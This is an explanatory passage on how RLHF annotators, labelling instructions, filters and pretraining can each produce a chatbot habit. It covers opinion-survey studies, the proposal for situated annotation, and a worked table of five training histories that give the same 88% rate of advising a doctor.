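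*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes chatbots' frequent use of emphatic self-correction, as in "it's not X, it's Y", mainly to RLHF. It acknowledges that its measurements can't establish the cause, because they don't compare models before and after RLHF.

The question also gets harder to answer over time. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes studies in which words that ChatGPT overuses abruptly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. Annotators hear this language too, and later models learn from it in pretraining. If a new model uses "delve", the word could have come from an older model through either the annotators or the pretraining data.

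### Whose opinions models resemble

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took another approach in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), giving models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and comparing their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and people over 65 were among the groups whose views the models reflected poorly.

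To link a model's leftward lean after training on human feedback to its annotators' politics, researchers would need the annotators' own answers to the questions put to the model. The comparison was instead with the US public, and many of OpenAI's annotators lived elsewhere. Even a close match with the annotators' answers wouldn't prove that their politics caused the lean, because the instructions or the example answers could have pushed the model in the same direction.

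Those models are now old, and Huang and colleagues argue that researchers often haven't shown that multiple-choice tests are relevant to real use. A model might choose "strongly agree" on a survey about healthcare and still give a user neutral advice.

More recent work asks people what they want from AI, instead of assuming that a model should match their opinions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what PRISM's participants had written about how an AI should behave and found direct conflicts. Some wanted a chatbot to seem human, and others objected to this. Some wanted strict guardrails, which others saw as censorship. No single model could match what all of these people wanted, however representative its annotators were.

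Many participants also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. Annotators can't express this distinction in an ordinary preference pair. For example, an annotator who wants a chatbot to be brief unless the user asks for detail can only choose the shorter or the longer answer.

### Recording the situation behind a choice

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), argue that even a perfectly representative group of annotators could produce misleading labels, because the same person may want different things in different situations.

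In one example, an annotator under acute stress compares two answers to someone asking for advice about stress. One offers practical ways to cope, the other offers sympathy, and the annotator chooses sympathy. The dataset doesn't record the annotator's stress, so training treats the choice as a general preference for sympathy, and the model may give less practical help to people who need it.

One proposal, *situated annotation*, would have annotators record their circumstances, values and reasons along with their choices. Real users would do the same after the model's release, because designers can't predict every situation in which people will use it. For example, if a user asks about feeling tired, an annotator might record that they preferred the answer recommending a doctor because they had once ignored a serious symptom. A user who had already seen two doctors could explain why that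 answer was useless to them.

Recording annotators' situations along with their preferences would recover some of the context that preference pairs leave out, and help a developer find out whether a model's habit came from a few annotators' circumstances. But Arzberger and colleagues make a theoretical case and don't test whether the extra information improves a model. They define a situation so broadly, from culture and religion to a person's mood, that no form could capture all of it. Asking about these things also intrudes on annotators' privacy, and annotators may not know why they preferred an answer.

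The proposal would also make gold labels harder to use, because a designer would first have to check whether an annotator who disagreed with one had a different situation in mind.

### Five histories of the same habit

Suppose researchers find that a chatbot tells tired users to "see a doctor" (answer B) 88% of the time. Each row of the table gives a different possible cause, using the formula for ideal training with β = 0.1. The starting model is equally likely to write A or B unless the row gives another figure.

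| Main cause | What happened | How often the chatbot writes B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The starting model already wrote B 88% of the time, and annotators split evenly | 88% |
| Instructions | Annotators would have split evenly, but a line about medical caution led 55% to choose B | 88% |
| Annotators' values | The instructions didn't mention caution, but 55% chose B because they were cautious people | 88% |
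| Filter | Annotators split evenly, then a filter removed 9 of every 50 votes for A | 88% |
| Later training | Annotators split evenly, then a stage without annotators gave B a bonus of 0.2 points | 88% |

Researchers can't distinguish these histories by counting replies, however many conversations they read. Real cases probably have several causes, and a separate safety classifier or the instructions given to the finished chatbot can add more.

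To separate these influences, researchers would need the starting model, the labels that the filter removed, a copy of the model from before the later stage, and an experiment with different instructions.

Outsiders are gaining more access to conversations than to training records. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot with outside groups, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. The researchers write questions about a sample of real conversations, and Claude answers them. They could learn how often Claude advises tired users to see a doctor, but they would need Anthropic's training records to find out why.
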